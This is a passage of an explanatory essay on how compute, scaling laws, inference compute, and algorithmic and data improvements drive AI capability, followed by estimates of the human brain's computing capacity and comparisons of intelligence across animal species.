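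The model uses σ = 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and learning its exact value would remove only about 2 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion. "Compute" in this model means the processors that run the artificial researchers, and Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute, so the low percentage does not show that substitution hardly matters. The model identifies a bottleneck within cognitive labour and does not answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

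In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the existing data and assumptions shakier than most people realize. The most informative trial would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues list such a trial among the data they would like from AI companies, but note that it would be expensive. They suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

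Managers might find it hard to answer precisely enough. In the equal-weights example, doubling one input raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2. Few people could reliably tell these apart in their own work. Larger changes separate the two cases better, and a company could cut a team's compute more easily than multiply it. With a tenth of its usual compute, a team would keep 18 per cent of its output if σ is 0.5 and 43 per cent if σ is 2.

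## How much capability does more computation buy in AI?

Developers of language models can train hundreds of small models with different amounts of compute and compare how well each one predicts text. These experiments come closer than most to changing one input at a time, and they have produced a formula for forecasting a large model's error before it is trained. Predicting how much capability a lower error will bring is harder. Separating the contributions of compute and better methods to progress in language models is harder still, because the effect of each depends on the other.

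### The scaling law

The error here is the same negative logarithm that training reduces, averaged over a large body of text. Researchers call it the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarized the results as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

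where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor: text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make this much error. A/N^α is the extra error that comes from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error that comes from training on only D tokens. The fitted constants, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reuse in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters removes 21 per cent of the size term, and doubling the tokens removes 18 per cent of the data term.

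Parameters and data can substitute for each other only up to a point. A model of unlimited size trained on 300 billion tokens would still have an error 0.25 above the floor. If the two exponents were equal, the error above the floor would be a decreasing function of the CES formula from the previous section, with σ = 1/(1 + α). An exponent of 0.35 gives σ = 0.74, which is below 1, so parameters and data are complements.

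### Splitting a fixed budget

A developer usually knows the budget in advance, as so many processors for so many weeks, and has to choose how large a model to train with it. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

With C fixed, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. Replacing D by C/(6N) in the scaling law leaves N as the only unknown. As N grows, the size term shrinks and the data term grows. Setting the derivative to zero finds the point where these changes cancel:

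αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is the fall in error from a small proportional increase in parameters, and the right side is the fall from the same proportional increase in tokens. At the best split they are equal, so neither input binds more tightly than the other. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

When α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of C. A compute budget 100 times larger should then go to a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the nearly constant ratio to the exponents being nearly equal. If both are about 0.35, the usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A.

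Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion on the budget of an existing model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Their new model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 5.76 × 10^23 they give for Gopher. The fitted formula predicts these errors:

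| | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Best split according to the formula | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.93 |

The language model Gopher was limited more by the amount of training data than by its size. Doubling its training tokens would have lowered the predicted error by 0.044, four times as much as doubling its parameters.

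The best split in the table differs from Chinchilla's because Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split more directly. In one method, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest error. The direct methods pointed to a model about a quarter of Gopher's size. The difference matters little, since the formula predicts almost the same error at 40 billion parameters as at 70 billion.

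Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher. The forecast therefore held at nearly 200 times the largest of the nine compute budgets, which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. They attribute much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower this rate as training proceeds, but Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so the errors they measured partway through came from models whose learning rate was still too high. As a result, they underestimated how well a model can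 perform after training on less data. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later researchers also attributed the difference to the small size of the 2020 models and to the decision to leave some of their parameters out of the count.

### Later revisions

The basic form of the law has survived, but researchers have revised its constants and the advice based on it. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), and Gundlach and colleagues report that the reanalysis put the floor at 1.8 instead of 1.69. Since Chinchilla's predicted error is 1.94, this would cut the amount still open to improvement from 0.25 to about 0.14. The floor also varies with the text, and *Chinchilla Scaling* cites work from 2024 in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data.

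The largest change is that developers no longer try to minimize error for a given amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is optimal only for that purpose. Running the model also takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so total compute has doubled once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. A smaller model takes less compute to run.

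The scaling law shows how much more training data a smaller model needs to reach the same error. If both exponents are 0.35 and the developer starts from the best split between model size and data, a model half the size needs 2.5 times as many tokens. This takes 25 per cent more training compute but halves the compute for every answer. A model a quarter of the size needs 16 times the tokens and four times the training compute. Below about 14 per cent of the original size, a model cannot reach the same error with any amount of data.

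*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares released models and finds that their size relative to the Chinchilla optimum has fallen by about half every 15 months. A model's training compute therefore determines its error less closely than it did when developers aimed for the optimum.

### From error to capability

When compute (C) is split in the best way between model size and training data, the error above the floor is proportional to C^−0.154. Ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of this error, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 in small experiments that used different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens. At that rate, halving the error above the floor would take about 1,700 times the compute.

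These small changes in average error can accompany large changes in what a model can do. According to the formula, Gopher typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.6 per cent and Chinchilla 14.4 per cent, yet Chinchilla answered far more exam questions correctly. An average over all tokens mostly reflects ordinary words, while the answer to a question may depend on a few difficult ones.

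Errors also compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, a model that gets 95 per cent of steps right completes the task less than 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Steady improvement per step can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability.

A model with lower error can still disappoint people. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 reinforced doubts within AI companies about larger pretraining runs. The article argues, however, that the race to scale up isn't over.

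Researchers therefore measure capability directly. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that OpenAI model a score of 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Cunningham and colleagues, cited in the previous section, estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, so the 17-point gain is roughly what 14 times the compute would have produced with the same software. The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks, because models eventually reach the maximum scores and developers can train specifically for the tests.

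METR, a research organization, tests AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. It finds out how long skilled people need for each task in a set, then has the agent attempt them. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 the best models were near the top of the range these tasks can measure, and METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable.

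A five-hour horizon describes an agent's performance on a particular set of tasks, at a success rate that would be unacceptable in many jobs. It doesn't mean that the agent can do everything a person does in five hours. METR (2026) notes that a single score describes an agent well if performance soon stops rising as the agent is allowed more money or tokens. If performance keeps rising, the score depends on the limit the evaluator set.

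### Compute at the moment of use

A trained model can use more compute on a problem by working longer on one attempt, which gives it room to plan, check and correct itself, or by making many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 independent attempts, but somebody would still have to recognize which answer was correct.

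According to METR's note, the accuracy of AlphaCode, a program that solves programming problems, rose from near zero with one attempt to over 15 per cent with 1,000 attempts and over 30 per cent with a million. The last doubling took a thousand times as much compute. The note also cites an experiment in which common methods of choosing among answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts when there was no automatic way to check the answers.

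The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how more computation affects recent agents by raising their token limit and recording when they solved each task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. On mathematics and academic questions, a limit of 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22 per cent. Agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8 per cent of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, and at least 30 million to complete one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

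Time horizons also depend on the token limit. AISI uses a stricter version in which the agent has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit. An evaluator who keeps the limit fixed will therefore underestimate both current ability and its growth.

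An attempt at a task that processes 50 million tokens takes little compute compared with training. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model of Chinchilla's size would use about 7 × 10^18 FLOP on each attempt, and 84,000 such attempts would use as much compute as its training run. But the model is trained once, whereas the extra inference compute recurs with every task.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates how much inference compute is needed to replace training compute, using published results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models from one band of training compute needed about 111,000 inference tokens to score 70 per cent, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The article gives this increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is only 14 times 111,000, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate that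 one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The increase in FLOP may be smaller than the increase in tokens, since a model with less training compute is often smaller and uses less compute per token. The comparison also uses the best models in each band, which differ in age and method as well as compute.

Ruiloba Portilla finds that performance eventually stops rising in every period examined, and that models with more training compute score higher at any number of inference tokens. In AISI's software and cybersecurity tests, performance often keeps rising to the end of the test. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. An agent that writes code can run it and see what fails, while a model answering a science question has little to check its answer against. On a set of health questions that AISI also tested,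 every model levelled off within its usual limit.

Inference compute can replace some training compute, but the rate varies widely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, but on one test of tool use, the smaller model gained more. Extra inference compute seems to help most when a model can already solve part of the problem.

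### How fast software improves

Models have also improved because developers use compute more efficiently. Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) defines software progress as the fall in training compute needed to reach the same capability due to better algorithms or data. If this year's methods need a tenth of the compute that last year's did, a training run of 10^25 FLOP now matches a run of 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods. Researchers call the 10^26 figure the run's effective compute, which is its actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

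Ho's best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Published estimates are mostly lower and have very wide margins of error. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, roughly a three- to fourfold improvement a year. Ho's guess implies a halving time of three and a half months, but it includes the stages of training after pretraining, which the older estimates mostly leave out.

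Researchers usually measure software progress by picking a level of capability and tracking how the training compute of the models that reach it falls over time. Companies rarely publish their compute, and few models reach exactly the same level, so comparing a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. For example, one of Ho's papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that relaxing this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

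A simpler comparison supports a figure of at least a few times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did, with about the same training compute. Ho derives a rate of two to five times a year from comparisons like this.

Comparing these rates with the growth of compute gives a rough estimate of how much each contributed to progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year. If software improved threefold a year, it accounted for 44 per cent of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. At Ho's tenfold rate the share is 62 per cent, and his interval runs from about a third to three quarters. The division is rough because the rates come from different periods. It also assumes that the gain from software would have been the same if compute hadn't grown, and Gundlach and colleagues found evidence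 against that.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and others had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions account for that estimated gain. They removed improvements one at a time from a small, up-to-date network, such as newer ways of keeping track of word order or of adjusting parameters. Most removals less than doubled the compute needed to reach a given error. Together, all the tested changes since 2012 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains.

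The 7.9 figure includes the effect of a complete change of architecture. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory of what they have read. The Transformer, which replaced them, can look back directly at all earlier tokens as it processes each one. Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures on the same web text, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters.

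The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 in the version of the paper that Ho discusses. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29 at two levels of error, which correspond to about the same amounts of compute on its fitted lines. The error above the floor falls with compute C as C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Without the tested improvements made since 2017, the Transformer's exponent was −0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

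Replacing Kaplan's split with Hoffmann's is the other gain that depends on scale, because the two rules lead to increasingly different models as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues project that at the 2023 compute level, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching to the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, and the better split reduces it by a factor of 3.7. With all other improvements included, the total reduction is a factor of 3,360. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that the same decade of inventions reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to better hardware.

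An obvious objection is that the projection extends far beyond the data. Ho notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude that he calls heroic. Even the factor of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, because by the paper's own fitted line an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that level of error, more than the LSTM experiments used. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, with the lines fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total moved from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, which few researchers have attempted.

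The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. If the effect holds, progress can't be divided cleanly between compute and algorithms. For example, a laboratory might replace its LSTM with a Transformer and raise its compute from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP. The Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at 10^15 FLOP but about 115 at 10^18, if the fitted lines continue that far. The extra factor of 14 requires both changes, so crediting it to algorithms or to compute is a matter of convention.

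The choice of baseline creates a similar problem. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design halves the compute needed at every scale. Under that assumption, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to improve by about 63 per cent a year against an LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that estimate the gain from mixtures of experts at 7 and 20 times, growing with compute. If those studies are right, even more of the measured progress depended on larger compute budgets.

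Forethought also estimates, from the earlier version of the paper, how fast pretraining methods would have improved with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that improvement would still have come from the Transformer. In forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, past rates would therefore overstate what researchers can achieve without more hardware. But today's larger compute budgets may have made it possible to find improvements that nobody could have noticed with smaller ones.

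### Gains from better data

Ho suspects that better data accounts for most software progress. He thinks the best argument for this is in Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and partly machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on this data. Millidge does, however, see signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

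Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the separate effects of better data and better training methods, using methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They trained each year's method on each year's data, with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they couldn't use the loss, which depends on the text. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

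Patel and Han conclude that gains from the method and from the data are mostly independent, because adding a contribution from each explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Yet multiplying the two separate gains, 12 and 3.7, gives 44, while their figure for both improvements together, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15 over six years. Contributions that add up in test scores don't have to multiply in compute. Separate gains overlap when developers combine them, as in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues.

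They also doubt that the result holds for the largest models. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can absorb more text of every kind, and strict filtering would leave it too little to train on. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but hurt with enough compute. The figure of 3.7 may also understate the value of better methods, because many were designed to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't appear in small ones. And the experiment covers only pretraining, whereas Patel and Han think much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

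Compute can also produce data directly. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT. This is a thirtyfold gain in software efficiency only if BERT's own training is left out. Training both models took 103 per cent of the original compute, so distillation saves compute overall only when many small models learn from the same large one.

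An earlier Epoch AI article distinguishes distillation, which mostly widens access to existing capabilities, from improvements that still work at the largest scales, which also increase the benefit of training a bigger model. Developers have responded to such improvements by buying more hardware. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold over the same years in which each unit of compute came to achieve more.

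## Does computing capacity explain differences in intelligence among animals?

Researchers cannot train the same brain twice with different amounts of compute, as engineers can with an artificial network, so they compare species whose brains already differ. Those species also differ in many other ways. Researchers also need to estimate how much computing a brain does, and most such estimates are for the human brain.

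### The human brain in FLOP/s

Carlsmith (2020) asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which he wrote for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. His main method is to estimate the computation needed to imitate the signals that brain cells send one another.

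Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along fibres to other neurons. The contact point between two neurons is a synapse, and a spike that arrives there makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The computation for this part of the brain's activity is therefore

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each spike adds a fixed number (the strength of the synapse) to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover complications, such as the rise and fall of a spike's effect over about 20 milliseconds. The resulting estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

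A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. This can add a lot of computation, even though the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because many models update every neuron 1,000 times a second or more, while a synapse needs no calculation until a spike arrives. A simple neuron model takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1.2 million. For 10^11 neurons, the total is between 5 × 10^14 and about 10^17 FLOP/s, still within Carlsmith's range.

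The estimates depend heavily on the assumed firing rate. Several earlier ones used about 100 spikes per second, but the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of even 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the brain normally uses. Carlsmith also includes learning, which changes the strength of synapses, and other chemical and electrical signals. He guesses that these add little to the total, mainly because they are slower or less precise than spikes, though he is unsure about learning.

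His other methods start from different facts:

| Starting point | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons (main method) | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| A program that detects edges and motion, as a stand-in for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| A network that classifies images, as a stand-in for part of the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
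| Communication between neurons, compared with that in supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| The least energy that ordinary computation can use, on a budget of 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10^21 |

The visual-cortex estimate shows how much these figures depend on guesswork. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, which gives 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity. These assumptions give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, but he describes both as largely made up. The energy limit is also uncertain, because it applies only to operations that erase information, and the brain may not compute that way.

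Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He cautions that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

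The figure also omits memory, the speed at which data moves, and software. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Carlsmith's most generous allowance per neuron, the worm would need about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, far less than an ordinary laptop provides. Yet when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, because researchers did not know enough about what the neurons do.

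Species can be compared despite an uncertainty of four orders of magnitude in computing capacity, because much of that uncertainty is common to all brains. This matters because the differences between species can be much smaller than the uncertainty. A human brain, for example, has only about a hundred times as many neurons as a cat's. If neurons in two species fire at similar rates and each spike takes a similar amount of computation to imitate, both quantities cancel, and the ratio of the brains' computing capacities depends only on how many synapses each has. Synapses are hard to count because they start to decay soon after death, so most researchers compare brain size or the number of neurons instead.

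### Size, relative size and neurons

Brain mass is the easiest measure, but heavy animals tend to have heavy brains whatever their abilities. Many researchers have therefore used brain size relative to body size. A common version is the encephalization quotient, with both masses in grams:

brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

The encephalization quotient divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected of a typical mammal of the same body weight. A 70-kilogram person with a 1.5-kilogram brain scores about 7, and a five-tonne elephant with a 4.6-kilogram brain scores about 1.3. Oddly, a 3-kilogram capuchin monkey with a 70-gram brain scores 2.8, while a 120-kilogram gorilla with a 500-gram brain scores 1.7. If the gorilla lost weight, its quotient would rise without any change in its brain.

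Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues made it practical to count the neurons in a brain. They dissolve brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei, stain the neurons' nuclei, and count a sample under the microscope. They found that brains of equal mass can contain very different numbers of neurons. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with ten times the neurons weighs about 35 times as much, while a primate brain with ten times the neurons weighs only about ten times as much. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one would weigh about 35 kilograms.

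In 2016, Olkowicz and colleagues applied the method to 28 species of birds. According to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, the brains of parrots and songbirds (the group that includes crows) have on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. The table gives approximate counts by both research teams, and a figure for honeybees from *Genetic Bottleneck and the Emergence of High Intelligence* (Khan, Saravanan and Venkatesan, 2024). The last column includes only neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, which in mammals contains the cerebral cortex.

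| Species | Brain mass | Neurons | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 14 million |
| Honeybee | 0.001 g | 0.96 million | No pallium |

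The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Most cerebellar neurons have only a few synapses each, so the total count overstates the elephant's capacity. The ratio of neurons in the pallium, the region that includes the cortex in mammals, to neurons in the cerebellum also varies among birds. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses neuron counts from Olkowicz and colleagues to calculate 1.6 pallial neurons for every cerebellar neuron in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.7 in other birds, compared with 0.26 in mammals.

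A researcher who wants humans to rank first can count cortical neurons instead of total neurons, or use relative instead of absolute brain size. Only tests of what the animals can do give an independent reason to choose one measure over another.

### Comparing species on the same tests

Deaner and colleagues (2007) drew on a meta-analysis of laboratory studies of 24 primate genera. The studies used many different tasks, so a statistical model combined the results into one score of general ability for each genus. Absolute brain size predicted these scores best. The encephalization quotient and similar measures that correct for body size predicted them poorly, and measures based on the neocortex, the largest part of the mammalian cortex, were no better than those based on the whole brain.

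A weakness of such a meta-analysis is that different laboratories tested different species in different ways. MacLean and colleagues (2014) instead gave the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes both tasks. In the first, an animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches someone move it to another. Searching the old place counts as an error. In the second, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent cylinder, and the animal must still reach around to the end instead of grabbing at the food through the wall.

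Absolute brain volume again predicted performance best, much better than volume corrected for body mass. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also did better, while social group size made little difference. Since most of the species were primates, the result is less certain for other animals. *Impulsive Animals* (2014), an article in the student magazine The Gist, notes that the Asian elephant seemed to be an exception.

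Thirty-six species don't provide 36 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose ten related monkeys inherited both large brains and patience from one ancestor. The two traits may have evolved together only once, perhaps by coincidence, but a simple plot would show ten points in agreement. If any two of n species have a correlation of r between their values, their average contains as much information as

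n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent species. For ten species and a correlation of 0.8, that is only 1.2.

One way to correct for this is to compare sister species and check whether the one with the larger brain scores higher. Their differences arose after the two lineages separated, so each pair is independent of the others. Phylogenetic regression is more general and uses the whole family tree. It fits a line through the species on the assumption that close relatives deviate from it in similar ways, so a deviation they all share counts as little more than one observation. Researchers usually estimate the strength of this resemblance from the data, because for some traits close relatives differ as much as distant ones. MacLean and colleagues used a phylogenetic analysis, so their result doesn't rest merely on the apes being alike.

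Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed the same data without correcting for shared ancestry. They argue that the correction is unnecessary because earlier studies found no effect of ancestry and because traits such as group size and diet vary greatly among close relatives. This argument is weaker for brain size, which close relatives tend to share. They also propose that the deliberate kind of self-control depends on the frontal pole, a brain region found only in monkeys and apes, and that it helps these animals keep their social groups together. But monkeys and apes all descend from one ancestor, so a difference between them and every other group is close to a single observation and could reflect anything that ancestor passed on.

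Their analysis of the tasks is more damaging to the earlier work. In a separate set of primate data, five tests of inhibition did not all measure the same thing. The test with the moved food grouped with waiting for a larger reward, but reaching around a transparent barrier did not. MacLean's two tasks may therefore measure two abilities. *The comparative science of "self-control"* also objects that many psychologists define self-control as giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which an animal reaching around a cylinder isn't doing.

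### Birds and bees

In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to three species in the crow family. The birds did as well as great apes, whose brains are many times larger. In *Bird brains*, Chappell (2016) points out that absolute brain size still predicted performance among the birds. A bird's brain seems to achieve more per gram than a primate's, as one would expect if the number of neurons matters more than their combined mass.

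Herculano-Houzel later argued that the number of neurons in the pallium explains differences in intelligence across birds and primates together better than brain size does. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites further support from outside the laboratory, a survey by Sol and colleagues in which birds with more pallial neurons more often showed innovative behaviour.

Parrots don't fit this view well. They have as many pallial neurons as some monkeys and do well when they have to wait for a better reward, but the four species tested in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* did much worse on the cylinder task than crows and ravens. They also improved markedly with practice. Either neuron counts are a poor guide to motor self-regulation, or the task measures it badly. Great tits, which are small songbirds, did better in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine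 bird* than this view would predict.

Bird and mammal neurons may also not be equivalent. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells whose long fibres connect distant parts of the mammalian cortex, and might need more neurons to perform the same computation. It also suggests that the bird forebrain's clustered layout could be more powerful than a layered cortex for some purposes. Carlsmith's method counts synapses and spikes, so equal numbers of neurons would mean equal computation only if bird neurons also had as many synapses as mammal neurons and spiked as often.

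Honeybees are a more extreme comparison, because a human brain has about 90,000 times as many neurons as theirs. *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), a review by the biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven, describes how honeybees navigate over several kilometres, sort pictures into categories and distinguish small numbers of objects. Honeybees can also learn a rule based on sameness. In one experiment, bees saw a colour at the entrance to a maze and found sugar by choosing the same colour inside. They then applied the rule to patterns they had not seen in training. Other bees learned the rule with smells and then applied it to colours.

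Chittka and Niven add that, in computer models, a few hundred neurons or fewer can be enough for simple forms of counting and categorization. They suggest that much of a large brain repeats the same circuits, which gives finer perception, more parallel processing and more storage, but not necessarily new kinds of thought. Large bodies also need larger neurons, which account for some of a large brain's extra mass.

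This is strong evidence that no one of these abilities proves an animal has a large brain, but weaker evidence that capacity doesn't limit intelligence in general. A bee passing a test of sameness shows that the test requires few neurons, but not how many different skills a million neurons could hold at once. On Legg and Hutter's measure, which rewards success across many environments, extra storage and finer perception would count as intelligence.

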